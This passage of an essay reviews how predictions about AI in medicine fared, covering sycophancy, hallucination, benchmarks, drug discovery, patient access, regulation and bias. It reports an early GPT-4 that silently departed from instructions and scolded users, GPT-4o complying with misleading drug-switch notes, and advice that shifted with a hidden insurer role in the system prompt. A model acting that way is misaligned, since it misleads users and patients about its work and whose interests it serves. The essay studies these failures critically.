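Lee said that the book had missed this problem entirely. The early GPT-4 had scolded him, and it often failed to follow instructions and did something else without saying so. Developers want a model that can work for hours on a task exactly as instructed, and Lee suspects that training it to comply may also make it agree too readily. Goldberg wondered whether some flattery might be useful, since much of medicine is persuading patients to do what is good for them. Kohane was warier of charm because he had learned in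 medical school that the most popular doctors are often very empathetic but not necessarily the best.

Goldberg asked whether somebody could simply turn sycophancy down, and Lee doubted that medicine would ever be completely free of it. He said that so many medical decisions rest on guesses and on a patient's values that AI would always have room to agree too much. This is true of judgement calls, but it does not excuse the failures in his own test, where the correct answer is in the textbook.

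It does seem possible to adjust how often models make errors of that kind. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write notes telling people to avoid one drug and take another, when the two were the same drug under different names. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told it it could refuse and asked it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it refused 47. Gates thought medical models would need extra training on when to be blunt, but hoped this would be unnecessary within three years.

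### Hallucination and how to measure it

Lee became less hopeful about hallucination as he learned more, first about retrieval and then about reasoning models. OpenAI's figures partly support his view of reasoning models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the new reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for o1. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone cannot explain the increase.

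Bubeck told Lee that hallucination was a solved problem in a "closed system", such as an AI scribe that works only from the recorded conversation. Daneshjou disagreed. She had turned down an AI scribe and kept her human one, partly because studies had shown that the software can make mistakes. She thinks language models are best used where the user can easily check the facts, such as when her nurse supplies the points for a letter to an insurer and the model writes it.

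In 2026, Lee told Signal Magazine that hallucination was still among the risks of using AI in medicine, and that society had not yet settled who is to blame when things go wrong.

When the authors wrote the book, their best measure of a model's medical ability was its score on the US medical licensing exam. Bubeck called the exam a great test for people but a poor one for AI, and blamed the lack of proper benchmarks for slowing adoption. Lee agreed in 2025 that evaluation had hardly deepened in two years. But a year later he was still telling Signal Magazine that AI scored in the 95th percentile on the exam.

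Lee pointed to two newer methods. The first, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for each, such as whether the answer sends a patient with an emergency to hospital, and another model marks the answers. This is much closer to practice than multiple choice, but it still grades text and does not track what happens to patients.

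Microsoft's ADeLe (2025) is a general method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task it has not tried, though Lee described it as another test of everyday medical and research tasks. It rates how much a task demands of 18 abilities and compares those ratings with the model's strengths. This is relevant to one of Bubeck's worries, that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in a truly new situation. A cardiologist has a fair idea of what another cardiologist would do, and Bubeck said people will want a human to supervise models until they understand them that well.

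### Why research may change before care

Gates expects AI to take over much of the work of organic chemists and laboratory technicians before it replaces doctors, because their work produces something testable. Bubeck agreed that discovery moves faster when there is a result to verify. Kohane added that drug developers know what effect they want to maximise, whereas clinicians often do not. Noubar Afeyan, whose firm Flagship Pioneering founds biotechnology companies, said in Microsoft's *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery* that hallucination is "a feature, not a bug" for his purposes. His teams want strange ideas and use laboratory tests to weed out the bad ones.

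Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check the proofs. Lee predicted in June 2025 that within five years AI would write proofs that a machine could verify but no mathematician could understand. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already written machine-verifiable solutions to three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, using the proof-checking language Lean, and AI systems have since proved new research results in the same way.

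A laboratory can test a molecule in days or weeks, but finding out whether a drug helps people takes years. Kohane said that many chemists and trial specialists would remain sceptical until an AI-discovered drug succeeded in phase III, the large trials that normally come before approval.

Whether that has happened depends on what counts as AI. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib, discovered using software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, had succeeded in two phase III trials. Rentosertib, for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer test of AI's contribution, because AI helped to find both the biological target and the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase II trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung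 capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 people.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, is the most optimistic of Lee's guests. He told Microsoft that scientists would "for sure" have a virtual cell within ten years, meaning a computer model that predicts how a living cell responds to changes within it. Such a model could reveal the causes of diseases and possible treatments. His main evidence was a paper in *Cell* whose 42 authors agreed that a virtual cell could be built, though many had doubted it before attending a workshop together. Their change of mind is remarkable, but the paper is still a forecast by people who want to build the model.

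The forecast surprised Lee, who had once assumed that solving protein folding would solve human biology and had since learned how much more complicated it was. Kohane pointed out that AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein structures, had decades of carefully collected data to learn from. Most work on virtual cells, he said, covers only how gene activity responds to a disturbance and ignores the rest of the cell's workings. Even those responses are difficult to predict, and Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that deep learning did not yet do better than simple linear models at predicting the effects of disturbing genes.

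Lee is attracted to the virtual cell because medicine is short of data. He cites an estimate that only 106 billion people have ever lived, too few to answer some genetic questions even with everyone's DNA, and imagines simulating trillions more. But a model trained on too few people cannot supply variation missing from its data, so the simulated people would be informative only if the model also captured the underlying physics and chemistry. Lee asked Topol whether to build a virtual cell from physics and chemistry or to learn it from measurements of living cells, and Topol said a serious attempt needed both.

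### Replacing doctors

Lee expects machines to take over more and more of doctors' skilled work, until patients are alarmed to hear that a doctor plans to do something without the computer. He still thinks there will always be human doctors, because people want an authority figure they trust when they are ill, and he is unsure whether they will ever see a machine that way.

Asked whether AI will replace doctors, Longhurst gave what he called the pat response, that it will replace only those who don't use it, and added that working without it may one day be almost unconscionable. Kohane thinks the question is badly framed because the world is running out of doctors. In his specialty, paediatric endocrinology, only half the training places fill each year. He also sees it as a paradox that the broad understanding of a person a family doctor needs is the hardest work to automate and the worst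 paid. Narrower specialties are easier to automate, and AI can already read heart ultrasounds very well.

Trust may protect doctors less than Lee supposes. Kohane was surprised by how many people already use AI as a mental health counsellor, which his mother, born in 1927, would never have tolerated. For prescriptions, regulation may be a bigger obstacle than trust. Bubeck told Lee in 2025 that AI would write them. A year later, Lee told Signal Magazine that several companies had the technology ready, but that it would take a few more years to reach practice because regulators have a say in whether it is safe.

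### "Patients like me"

Lee would like doctors to be able to ask how the 500 most similar patients were diagnosed and treated, and how they fared. This differs from the approach taught in medical schools, where students learn to reason like detectives, from clues to a cause. In June 2025 he expected this "patients like me" approach to become real "within our lifetimes" and saw no remaining barriers.

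By 2026 he had an example, a model that Microsoft, Epic and Yale had trained on millions of anonymised records. It uses the method behind ChatGPT, but predicts the next medical event instead of the next word. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. The model generates many possible futures from a patient's history, and the estimated risk of a heart attack, for example, is the share of those futures that include one. On 78 tasks it generally matched or beat single-purpose models. It differs slightly from what Lee describes, because it simulates futures for one patient instead of looking up 500 real patients.

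Both methods have a problem that more data will not fix. Suppose doctors give the stronger of two drugs mainly to their sickest patients. More of those patients may die even if the drug works better, and a search of similar records would then make the weaker drug look better. Matching patients by how ill they were helps only if someone recorded how ill they were. Records also contain things people wrote to get paid. After a dermatologist froze a growth off Lee's cheek, Lee read in his notes that the growth had prevented him from wearing a COVID mask safely. Nobody had mentioned this during the visit, but it qualified the clinic for full reimbursement.

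In August 2025 Lee said he hoped that in two years all the data doctors and nurses had so painfully recorded would "actually amount to something meaningful in the care of patients". The Epic model is a real step towards that, but to fulfil his hope, someone would have to show by August 2027 that patients do better when their doctors use it.

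## Patients' access, rules, values and bias

Goldberg wrote the book's chapter on patients, "The AI-Augmented Patient". In *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*, by Lee, deBronkart and Farr, Lee recalls that he and his co-authors on the book expected AI to be a lifeline for people who cannot easily get care. This was their greatest hope, since even people with no doctor usually have a mobile phone. They also thought AI would help patients research their treatment and might join doctor and patient as a third member of the care team. Goldberg was more wary of people using AI on their own. She wrote that "it matters which humans are in the loop", citing years of "Dr. Google" and COVID misinformation.

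### Patients who do their own research

Dave deBronkart learned the value of research long before ChatGPT. In January 2007 an X-ray of his stiff shoulder happened to show a tumour in his lung, which had spread from his kidney. In the best available study, people in his condition had a median survival of 24 weeks. His doctor suggested an email list for patients, whose members knew things no journal had published, including how to survive the side effects of the drug he was about to take. By September he seemed to have beaten the cancer. His oncologist later said in the *BMJ* that he wasn't sure deBronkart could have tolerated enough of the drug without this preparation.

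He now puts his questions to a chatbot, sometimes for hours, and likes the fact that this takes up none of his doctors' time. But a model needs a patient's data to be of much use, and patients often struggle to get it. DeBronkart knows a father of two children with rare mutations who deals with four hospitals. All four use Epic, but their doctors cannot see one another's records, so the father compiles them himself. DeBronkart wants a law against keeping data from people who need it, partly so that entrepreneurs can build better tools.

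His story is a good argument for informed patients but a weaker one for chatbots. People on the email list had first-hand experience of the treatment, and he checked what they told him with his clinicians before acting on it. He also told Lee that people often turn to AI because they can't get an appointment, but those people may have nobody to check its answers with.

At the first roundtable from Microsoft Research, Goldberg said that the lack of progress for patients was "by far the most frustrating thing". She wanted a service that would take in her whole medical record, without any worry about privacy, and answer her questions as a specialist would, but in May 2025 she knew of none. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the United States connect their medical records to the chatbot. This is close to what she asked for, except perhaps on privacy, because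 the main US health privacy law binds hospitals and insurers but generally not technology companies that patients give their own records to.

Kohane only partly agreed with her. He said people with health problems were already using AI routinely because medicine was failing them. Even young doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor, and he saw the same failure in Britain and France. Someone who faces a six-month wait will photograph a rash and ask a chatbot what it is.

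Neither Goldberg nor Kohane could say whether patients who consult AI end up better off. In the series' final roundtable, Goldberg cited a figure of 50 million medical queries a day to Microsoft's Copilot and Bing, and wondered why she did not hear more stories, good or bad. Such stories would not settle the question, because at that volume even a one-in-a-million success or disaster would happen 50 times a day. Goldberg was right that somebody should be studying ordinary use, and Kohane pointed out that patients have nowhere to report how well the AI did.

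Lee considers the prediction that AI would empower patients correct, but says his "big miss" was failing to ask who would use it and when. Christina Farr, a consultant and investor, told him that people are most engaged with their health during pregnancy, menopause or cancer, and that technology has had far less success changing the habits of people with type 2 diabetes. Lee had also thought patients would want a purpose-built app, but such apps had not spread as widely as he expected.

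He also noticed that patients ask different questions from doctors. Kohane's examples included how to follow a ketogenic diet and how to tell whether an illness is flu. An AI's high score on the medical licensing exam is little help here, because a worried patient may leave out the key finding and be unable to judge the answer.

Goldberg feared that AI was making health care less equal because its users were mostly better-off and better-connected people. Kohane agreed, and said that Harvard professors were paying at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a private "concierge" doctor. But his example shows unequal access to human doctors, which a cheap chatbot might reduce. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine was more worried about hospitals. She told Microsoft that anyone with a smartphone can use a powerful model, but a health system also needs good governance to use one safely,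 and a rural hospital in Nebraska has less money for that than a rich one in a city. None of them had figures on use by income. DeBronkart cited an Israeli study in which 18% of adults, and 25% of those under 25, regularly used AI for medical questions, which suggests a gap by age.

### Where there is no doctor

The Gates Foundation has funded many AI health projects in Africa. Gates told Microsoft Research that some of the pilots advise patients directly on a narrow subject, such as pregnancy or the symptoms of an infection, while others help health workers. He eventually wants AI that can advise as broadly as a doctor who knows the area. The models will need training in African languages and dialects, and in local diseases such as malaria, but he considers that straightforward.

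Gates thinks poor countries should be bolder than rich ones. Most people in Africa never meet a doctor, he said, so "you're comparing it to nothing", and recent funding cuts have left African health systems with even less. This is a fair point, but many people who never see a doctor do see a nurse, a pharmacist or a community health worker, so "nothing" is not always the right comparison. A chatbot that wrongly tells a mother her child's fever can wait is worse than no chatbot. In the Nairobi study, clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors. This supports the pilots that help health workers, but it isn't evidence for a chatbot on its own, because the study's patients had already reached a clinic.

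The prediction that mattered most to Goldberg was that AI would be used among the half of humanity without decent care. In August 2025 she still saw little such use, and thought Gates would have known if there were more.

### Licences, logs and prescriptions

Goldberg said of the book's chapter on regulation, "We totally punted." The authors had no ideas of their own, so they printed a conversation with GPT-4 on the subject.

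Adams told Lee about a proposal by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal to regulate generative AI as if it were a clinician. The AI would have to complete a certain amount of training, pass tests, keep up with the medical literature, report its performance and in some form answer for its mistakes. Lee had considered a similar idea while writing the book and rejected it. He was still sceptical in 2025, because medical licensing relies on many untested assumptions that examiners cannot make about a model: that the candidate is human, cares about life, has common sense and shares an understanding of the world with other people.

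Kohane replied that the rules for doctors are not so rigorous either. Doctors who often handle high-risk deliveries get better results than those who rarely do, yet regulators set no minimum number and patients don't hear about it. Hospitals supervise inexperienced doctors. As a resident he resented patients who asked for the senior doctor, but he now thinks they had a point. He would supervise an AI in the same way and let it work alone once it had handled, say, a thousand cases.

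A record like that is better evidence than an exam, but it doesn't fully answer Lee. It covers only the kinds of cases that have come up, and common sense matters most in cases that haven't. Kohane also did not mention that a company can replace a model overnight with a version that has no record of its own, whereas a resident with a thousand deliveries remains the same person.

Kohane's other proposal, MedLog, would at least make such a change visible. He took the idea from syslog, a computer's running record of events in its operating system. He fears a catastrophe caused by a systematic error that nobody notices, such as a model that sets a drug's dose 20% too high, so that complications rise from 1% of patients to 5%. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug might see one complication instead of none and not suspect a problem, but among 10,000 patients there would be 500 complications instead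 of 100.

To catch this, software would log every AI contribution to a medical decision, recording the context, the exact version of the model and the data it had received. Analysts could compare entries from many patients and spot a practice that was "turning a little weird". If a patient died, investigators could look up what information the model had and judge whether its decision was right, much as they use the black box after a plane crash.

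Kohane's list leaves out what happened to the patient afterwards, which his own example depends on. *A Global Log for Medical AI* (Noori et al., 2025), the published version of the proposal, includes this outcome as one of nine fields in each entry. The fields also include the model, the user, the inputs and outputs, and any feedback. The outcome will be the hardest to fill in, since it may come months later and at a different hospital.

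Goldberg wanted rules soon and argued that they can help an industry. Biotechnology flourished in Cambridge, Massachusetts, she said, after the city told companies how to dispose of laboratory waste. She overstated the case when she said that the United States had no standing regulation of medical AI, since California's disclosure law was already in force and the Food and Drug Administration had been clearing AI devices for years. Kohane feared rules that "lock down the present". He hoped that health care leaders would use the lack of rules to propose their own, but had seen no sign of them doing so.

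Utah has since tried something close to his scheme. Bubeck predicted AI prescribing, and it has arrived there sooner than Lee expected. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that an AI from Nolla Health could now prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

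Five hundred patients are enough to reveal a common problem. But if a treatment seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, the first 500 would probably include no such case. That is acceptable for acne creams, but Utah would need a much longer period of supervision for a blood thinner.

### Consent

Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, was surprised by how many hospitals do not think they need to tell patients about AI scribes. She believes patients have a right to know, at least until AI is so common that everyone expects it. She holds this view even though her survey found that people were less satisfied with an AI-written message once they knew its origin.

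She also questioned whether AI should need special consent. Patients cannot see into a doctor's brain either, and do not know whether the doctor is tired, up to date or good at the procedure. Medical errors kill an outrageous number of people, she said. She called the demand for special consent "AI exceptionalism" and feared that too high a standard would keep patients from benefiting. Goldberg said of consent to AI, "Don't want it. Don't need it."

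Ravitsky's comparison is a good argument against requiring doctors to ask permission before they consult a model, though it could equally be a reason to tell patients more about their doctors. It is much weaker for AI scribes, because a recording of a private conversation can leak or end up with a company, and a tired doctor creates no such risk. Goldberg's position does not reflect this difference.

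### Whose interests a model serves

Kohane is less worried about hallucination than about a model's values. He gives the example of his dentist, who proposed an expensive procedure to him when he was a trainee. A few weeks later, Kohane overheard the dentist at a party wondering whether the spring's procedures would bring in enough money to fix up his yacht.

Kohane and several colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-4, in a paper he lists as *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024). They described a boy who was short, though not abnormally so, with low but measurable growth hormone and otherwise unremarkable tests. They told GPT-4 that it was a paediatric endocrinologist and asked whether the boy should receive growth hormone. It said yes and explained why very well. In a separate session, they told it that it worked for the insurance company, and it said no, with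 better scientific reasons. Kohane, himself a paediatric endocrinologist, tended to agree with the second answer. In a child without a deficiency, years of treatment add only a couple of inches, can cause other problems, and cost tens of thousands of dollars a year.

This is one case, and two human doctors in those jobs might well have disagreed in the same way. But a patient knows that the insurer's doctor works for the insurer, while a model may get its role from a system prompt, text that the company adds and the user never sees. A test of medical knowledge would not reveal that role, since both answers drew on sound medicine. MedLog could reveal it, but only if its entries included the system prompt.

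In Lee's example, a human scribe wrote the line about a COVID mask in his notes. This was upcoding, which means recording a visit in a way that brings in more money. Lee suspected that an AI scribe would not have done it. Kohane's answer was, in essence, "Today, it will not do it." He said that most hospitals are losing money and upcoding is standard practice, so they will adjust an AI that interferes with it. He expected the same with MRI scans, which are useful but also very profitable. A hospital may not welcome a model that correctly classifies a scan as unnecessary.

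The growth-hormone case suggests how easy this would be. A hospital would not have to retrain anything, only add a sentence to the prompt.

In the final episode, Kohane hoped for AI agents that act only for the patient and ignore cost, leaving politicians to decide what a country can afford. But his own case shows that loyalty to the patient is not enough, because GPT-4 gave what he considered the worse advice when it played the boy's doctor.

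### Bias in models and in doctors

Lee admitted that the book had "underplayed" bias. Roxana Daneshjou first encountered bias in genetics, where most studies covered people of European ancestry, which left her out. In dermatology, researchers were reporting that AI could diagnose skin disease as well as a dermatologist. She and her colleagues collected their own images of a range of skin tones and found that the models did significantly worse on brown and black skin. Further training on diverse images removed the gap.

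Her team later tested several language models for false beliefs about race that earlier research had found among medical trainees. Every model repeated some of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced answers recommending that doctors take race into account when calculating kidney function, because of supposed differences in muscle mass. She told Lee in 2025 that the team had not fully checked newer models.

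Murray described to Microsoft Research a program for predicting missed appointments, which shows how a biased prediction can lead to worse care. Patients who are double-booked because they were predicted to miss an appointment have to compete with someone else for the slot if they turn up. A less careful hospital could simply have started using the program.

Kohane objects when people treat bias as a special fault of AI. He says that well over 100,000 doctors also have biases, which he has no practical way to measure or change. With AI, he can measure bias cheaply and at scale, and correct at least some of it. Daneshjou's work on skin images supports his view, though finding the gap required a researcher who suspected it and had the images to test for it.

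Another study she worked on, with Matt Groh, is harder for him to answer. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions with help from a model that performed fairly across skin tones. In some situations they became more accurate on both light and dark skin, but the accuracy gap between the two grew. The doctors had been told that the model was fair, yet they trusted it more often on white skin. Correcting the model is therefore not enough, and Daneshjou wants researchers to measure the doctor and the AI together. That seems right, since hospitals intend to use them together.

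### Public health

In the episode on public health, Umair Shah complained that technology companies "gravitate towards healthcare delivery". He attributed this partly to familiarity and partly to money, since treatment receives 95 or 96 cents of every health dollar. He compared public health to the linemen who protect a star quarterback and whose names nobody knows. He said that when public health programs succeed and tuberculosis declines, governments cut their funding and the disease comes back.

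Lee replied that people like him are even narrower and go straight to diagnosis. "I did this, too," he said, and in the finale he called himself "definitely guilty" of it. He also conceded that the book's prediction about finding new knowledge in population data was coming true more slowly than he had expected.

Kohane added a reason for humility from his time as a medical student, when he studied how much medicine had contributed to the rise in human lifespan over two centuries. He found small gains from vaccines and antibiotics, and credited the rest to nutrition and sanitation. He wanted to know how to make medical knowledge as widespread as clean water.

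Goldberg doubted that AI could do much for public health, which improves when people stop smoking, eat and sleep better and exercise more. She did not see how a model would bring that about. Farr had made a similar point about health technology in general, saying that nobody has really shown that digital nudges change how people live.

But Shah's proposals were more modest. He thought AI could take over 80% of an epidemiologist's data processing, help officials draft the announcement of a measles outbreak and answer questions on a health department's website. None of these uses requires people to change their behavior, for example by giving up smoking, and Goldberg agreed that good data had mattered in the pandemic. Shah cited a survey in which at least two-thirds of local health agencies rated their capacity to use AI as low or less than ideal. He blamed budget cuts and his colleagues' hesitation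 about what they could do with it.
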